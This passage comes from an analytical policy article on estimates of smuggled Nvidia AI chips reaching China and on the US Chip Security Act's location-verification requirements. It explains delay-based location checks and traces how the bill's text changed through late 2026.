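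Epoch AI gives the model's 90 percent interval as 17,000 to 772,000 chips, so the upper bound is about 45 times the lower bound. People who quote the estimate often leave out the interval. For example, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says on a campaign page that an estimated 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled in 2024, but doesn't give a range for the number of chips.

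### The share of China's computing power

Grunewald and Fist also estimated the smuggled share of the computing power that China acquired in 2024. For training AI models, they estimated a share between 1 and 40 percent, with a median of 10 percent. For inference, or running trained models, the range was 1 to 30 percent, with a median of 6 percent.

Grunewald and Fist compared the smuggled chips with two other sources of AI chips for China, Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Reuters had reported that Nvidia sold 1 million H20s in 2024. The 910C combines two of the processor dies used in the older 910B, and reports said that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made 2 to 3 million of these dies for Huawei. If three-quarters of the finished chips worked, those dies would yield 750,000 to 1.125 million 910Cs. Grunewald and Fist added their own estimate of what SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer,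 had produced.

They then estimated how much of each chip's theoretical speed developers could use. For training, they assumed 40 percent for the H100 and the 910C, and 60 percent for the H20. For inference, they assumed 12 percent for the H100 and the 910C, but 80 percent for the H20, whose memory is unusually fast for its computing power.

These assumptions explain why the inference share is lower. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's raw speed, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a later estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria. So an H20 running at 80 percent of its capacity is about as good for inference as an H100 running at 12 percent. For training, the H20 is worth less than a quarter of an H100. Alongside a million legal H20s, 140,000 smuggled chips therefore look much less important for inference than for training.

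Grunewald and Fist's figures for Huawei may be too high. Their comparison for 2024 starts with at least 2 million dies from TSMC alone. ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 that China had made about 650,000 910C chips and 600,000 910B chips since production began in early 2024, which would take around 1.9 million working dies over about two years. If Huawei had fewer working chips in 2024 than Grunewald and Fist assumed, smuggled chips made up a larger share.

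The figures of 40 percent for training and 30 percent for inference are the upper ends of the report's ranges, and they apply only to computing power that China acquired in 2024. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper from a vendor of location-checking technology, leaves out the 2024 limit and says that up to 40 percent of China's AI training capabilities and up to 30 percent of its inference depend on smuggled chips.

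Later estimates cover China's whole stock. ChinaTalk's figures imply that smuggled chips provide about a quarter of the computing power inside China, and Epoch AI puts the share at roughly a third. Chinese companies also rent a lot of computing power abroad, and counting it lowers the smuggled share in ChinaTalk's estimate to about 16 percent.

### Later estimates of the total

Most later estimates use H100-equivalents, which convert different chips to the number of H100s with the same computing power. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200, a Blackwell chip, as about two and a half. The unit matters more for 2025 than for 2024 because smugglers had begun to move Blackwell chips. The table gives each median, with its 90 percent interval in brackets.

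| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

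The table uses Epoch AI's version of all the figures, so Grunewald and Fist's median is slightly below the 140,000 that they published.

Epoch AI began with a list of cases from indictments and press investigations. By the end of 2025, these cases covered about 157,000 chips that had allegedly been diverted or gone missing, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. The widely quoted figure of nearly 300,000 comes from this H100-equivalent total. The Supermicro case, with 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the Megaspeed case, with 111,000, make up about nine-tenths of it.

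The Megaspeed figure is in dispute. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It hasn't said how many it found in those warehouses. Nvidia also told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Without Megaspeed, the list's total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

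The list may also leave out large cases. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more than the total on Epoch AI's list. However, the claim comes from two people who know the executive, and some of the chips may be ones that Megaspeed bought.

To estimate a total from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known. It used a median of 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling is as easy to detect as tax evasion, and the total is eight times larger at 10 percent than at 80 percent. After discounting for false or exaggerated allegations, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

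The other half of Epoch AI's model estimates sales inside China at about 700,000. It takes its 2024 range of 38 to 150 vendors directly from Grunewald and Fist, and restates their range for sales per vendor as 204 to 12,000 chips a year. If they overestimated what a typical vendor sells, Epoch AI repeats the mistake. The two halves also use some of the same press reports. The combined estimate is therefore only a partly independent check on the 140,000. Its best new evidence, from the Supermicro indictment and the Megaspeed audit, is of little use for estimating smuggling in 2024 because it mostly concerns Blackwell chips, which Nvidia launched in December of that year.

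ChinaTalk's total is even less independent, because it adds Grunewald and Fist's 140,000 for 2024 to its own 312,000 for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips as a full H100, but Grunewald and Fist's model includes a substantial share of A100s, so Epoch AI converts the same estimate to only 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's 2025 figure was 240,000 until news of the Supermicro case led Zakaria to raise the lower bound.

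In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) gives a similar estimate without naming its source: smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This could be Epoch AI's 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI is more likely, because its figure counts chips and the interview mentions its model alongside CNAS's. If the number came from ChinaTalk, Tavenner has confused H100-equivalents with chips.

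Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on how many chips vendors sell. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 64,000 to 107,000 chips. Legal sales of Malaysian-made servers through Hong Kong could also produce this gap, because importing countries often record where goods were made and exporting countries often record where they are going next. The comparison would miss any servers that smugglers declared as toys and any that reached China from other countries.

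## The recommendations, chip location checks and the Chip Security Act

Grunewald and Fist made five recommendations besides a larger budget for BIS. Location verification, a technical check of whether a chip is in a given region, has come closest to becoming law. It is the main subject of the Chip Security Act. In early December 2026, congressional leaders planned to attach the act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill.

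### Sellers, records and informants

Grunewald and Fist wanted chip companies to check their customers more thoroughly, require their distributors to do the same, and share their plans confidentially with BIS. They argued that stronger checks by Nvidia and its distributors would cover most smuggling cases, since Nvidia can refuse to supply partners that don't cooperate.

Nvidia took a step in this direction on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free GPU-tracking software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push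 aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that a new compliance chief will report to Huang and the board. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. Nvidia made its announcement the day before House members questioned Huang under oath, so pressure from Congress is a more likely explanation than the 2025 CNAS report.

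Grunewald and Fist also proposed that anyone who sells or moves more than 100 controlled chips should notify BIS within a month if the deal involves a foreign company or location. BIS would store the notices in a database. They thought BIS could do this with its existing powers and budget, and they drafted the regulation. Large sellers already track most of this information. However, a trader could stay under the threshold by buying a dozen eight-chip servers at a time, unless BIS added up related orders. A June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would similarly allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of each chip's location and current user and to make companies in the supply chain provide the details.

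The paper suggested making export enforcement a top priority for the intelligence agencies and setting up a joint team of their analysts and BIS staff. The agencies could then map smuggling networks and warn of shipments before they left. BIS already had an intelligence unit, but it mainly helped review licence applications, which Grunewald and Fist considered largely irrelevant to banned chips. Their view was reasonable in June 2025, but companies have since applied for licences to sell millions of H200s to China. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for Commerce to work with intelligence officials to enforce the chip controls.

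The last proposal was to pay informants. In April 2025, two months before the paper appeared, Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a bipartisan bill that would fund such payments from the penalties violators pay. It followed a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalty and had paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion. At those rates, the $126 million penalty in Grunewald and Fist's example of 2,100 smuggled chips would earn an informant between $12.6 million and $37.8 million.

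Grunewald and Fist also wanted Congress to allow qui tam lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the proceeds. Such suits produced about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered in fiscal 2022 under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Like the plan to fund BIS from fines, qui tam suits and payments to informants depend on culprits who can pay. They would therefore work best against established distributors and manufacturers, whose employees are also well placed to notice a suspicious order. Rounds's bill is not among the three chip measures that leaders chose for the defence bill, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act directs Commerce to consult widely but does not mention paying informants.

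### How a location check works

The method that Grunewald and Fist favour measures how quickly a chip answers a message. It uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a query containing a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures the time since it sent the query.
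4. The server works out the greatest distance that the signals could have covered in that time.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the signals spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way:

200 km × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km

The chip must therefore be within 500 km of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

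The method can show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside. For example, a reply after 40 milliseconds means only that the chip is at most 4,000 km away. That range includes Shenzhen, but the chip could also be in the next building on a congested network.

The servers also have to be in the right places. A server in Singapore can easily cover Johor, the neighboring Malaysian state. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. Cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delays, so even a chip that hasn't been smuggled may need a server close by to meet that limit. CSET estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News.

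This method is much less precise than GPS, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, argues that it is harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls. In Grunewald and Fist's version, the owner chooses when to run the check, and the chip designer learns only the chip's approximate location. Nvidia could add the feature to existing chips through a firmware update.

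### What the checks would catch

Grunewald and Fist suggest that buyers verify each chip's location within a month of shipping and regularly after that. If a notable batch stopped responding, the chip designer would investigate and tell BIS. BIS would then know which chips were missing and who had bought them, though the check wouldn't show where they had gone.

In the Malaysian case, monthly location checks would have been more useful than an inspection. The chips would have failed a check within weeks of leaving the rented data centre, and BIS could have traced the order back to the shell company.

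A missing reply is only a reason to investigate, because a chip that is still in its box, like those in Megaspeed's boxed servers, can't respond to a query. An honest company that was slow to install its servers would also fail the one-month check, so someone would still have to visit.

In 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared this method with the alternatives by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip were not secure enough, and some had other problems.

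The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and detection rates. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. This result depends on the range of assumptions they simulated, and it compares the two methods only with each other. The researchers still think delay checks have serious limitations and recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. They expect the checks to raise smugglers' costs, but say it is unknowable how much smuggling this would deter.

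### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. That version, reproduced by congress.wiki, would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS if a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern.

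The House loosened these requirements within months. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, allowed on-site audits or a certificate from an American company in place of delay checks. The House Rules Committee (2025) also published an amendment dated 29 August that still required location verification but doubled the deadline to one year.

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a version that combined the longer deadline with the choice of methods. The committee approved it 42–0, according to the bill tracker *HR-3447-119*. A unanimous vote is unusual for a bill that the industry opposed, but this version was considerably weaker than the original.

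Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an audit has much the same weakness as the Malaysian inspections if the owner knows when the inspectors are coming. Rehman also criticises the deadlines, but notes that Commerce could act sooner.

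In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered a version for the fiscal 2027 NDAA. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, keeps the one-year deadline and the choice between audits, attestations by reliable companies, and delay checks. It also gives Commerce more discretion:

- The final rule "may" require companies to report chips that fail a check. The original bill made reporting compulsory.
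- Commerce has to require security mechanisms only to the extent that this fits its own recommendations, due 210 days after the bill becomes law.
- Commerce can waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness, other powers have not dealt with foreign competition and the rules no longer serve national security. It must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.
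- Commerce can add stronger mechanisms later, but a first round could take up to four years: two for the assessment and two more to impose them.

The Commerce Department could use this text to build a strict system of location checks, but if it were reluctant, it could settle for scheduled audits and attestations and might never learn which chips had gone missing. The rule would also cover only chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad after it took effect, so it would do little about those already in China.

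Senate support came later. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, and other members were still calling for a committee vote on chip legislation (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). By 15 July negotiators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the Senate's defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026, posted by the Office of Senator Banks). Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

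Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. As of 4 December, they had not released the final text. Faisal says the Chip Security Act would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text accepts inventory software alone, it will allow a method that CSET's researchers consider insufficiently secure.

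Congress passes the NDAA every year, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law, but Congress could still remove it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied against a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, and Congress left it out of that year's NDAA.

### Feasibility, security and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies, has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". According to the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, technology and semiconductor trade groups also wrote to oppose it, arguing that the technology needed years more review and validation "at a global deployment scale". The fund replies that nobody can validate the technology on that scale without deploying it, and that working prototypes already run on H100s.

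Nvidia has weakened the industry's case. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia also reportedly told Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, in private that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in MIT Technology Review. Foster backs the bill and has an interest in saying so, but the remark goes little further than what Nvidia has said publicly.

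Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets customers track the location of their GPUs, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025) reported. Its tracking tool now covers 100,000 GPUs, according to Voltgrid News. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't prove that the checks would work on customers who want to deceive them. Tracking those customers' chips is harder than helping a cooperative company track its own.

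Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects instead that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or train models for an intermediary with Chinese connections. This is true, and location checks can't detect Chinese developers who rent chips abroad. But the Chip Security Act is meant to find chips that have moved, and other measures, including Commerce's new remote-access rules and a provision in the AI Overwatch Act, deal with renting.

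Critics also worry that the mechanisms would introduce security flaws or let the US government switch off other countries' computers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether the bill would preserve global trust in American technology. The fear of a remote off switch has some basis, since the plans Foster described to Reuters in May 2025 included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up.

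Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables chips outside a set area, or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. The text doesn't mandate physical changes to hardware for location checks, and it exempts chips inside the United States. If Commerce adds stronger mechanisms, it must prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. These provisions answer the objection to the bill as written, but foreign buyers would have to trust that a later Congress won't require more.

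### How much influence the paper had

The CNAS paper cites the Chip Security Act, so the paper can't have prompted the bill, though earlier work by the same group of researchers may have. In a 2024 study from the institute where Grunewald works, Brass and Aarne found that software-only delay checks seemed feasible and relatively cheap, and suggested combining them with a central register of chips. Grunewald and Fist had also analysed a notification system before 2025.

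Early in May 2025, before the bill's introduction, TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cited Fist's view that delay checks could identify the country a chip was in. Journalists were therefore consulting the same experts while Foster was preparing legislation, but this doesn't show that Foster or Cotton got the idea from them.

The July 2025 draft contains a stronger hint that its drafters borrowed from the paper. Five weeks after the paper recommended measuring delays to "trusted landmark servers", the draft listed checks through a "trusted, landmark server". But "landmark" is an established term in research on locating computers on the internet, so the drafters could have found it elsewhere.

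The AI Action Plan appeared six weeks after the paper and also backed exploring location verification. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has confirmed that the administration is exploring it, according to the CAIS Action Fund. The timing is again consistent with the paper having influenced policy, but the bill and Brass and Aarne's study had already made the proposal public.

The best-documented use of the paper is as a source for the scale of chip smuggling. The CAIS Action Fund, Epoch AI and CSET's researchers all use or refer to its estimate, and ASF and GeoComply cite it in their report supporting the bill. GeoComply has a commercial reason to support the bill. The bill's supporters in Washington also had other evidence. Before the committee vote in March 2026, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cited a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion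 worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months, and a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

There is better evidence for what drove the bill forward in late 2026. In Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), lawmakers and advocates said that news of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent had made chip legislation more likely to pass. The woman is a former Megaspeed executive, and the suspicion rests on reports of what US intelligence officials believe, according to Mollman.

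The bill has also moved away from what the paper recommended. Grunewald and Fist wanted software checks because they thought manual and one-off inspections were too easy to fool. Congress has since made software checks one of several options, including on-site audits.
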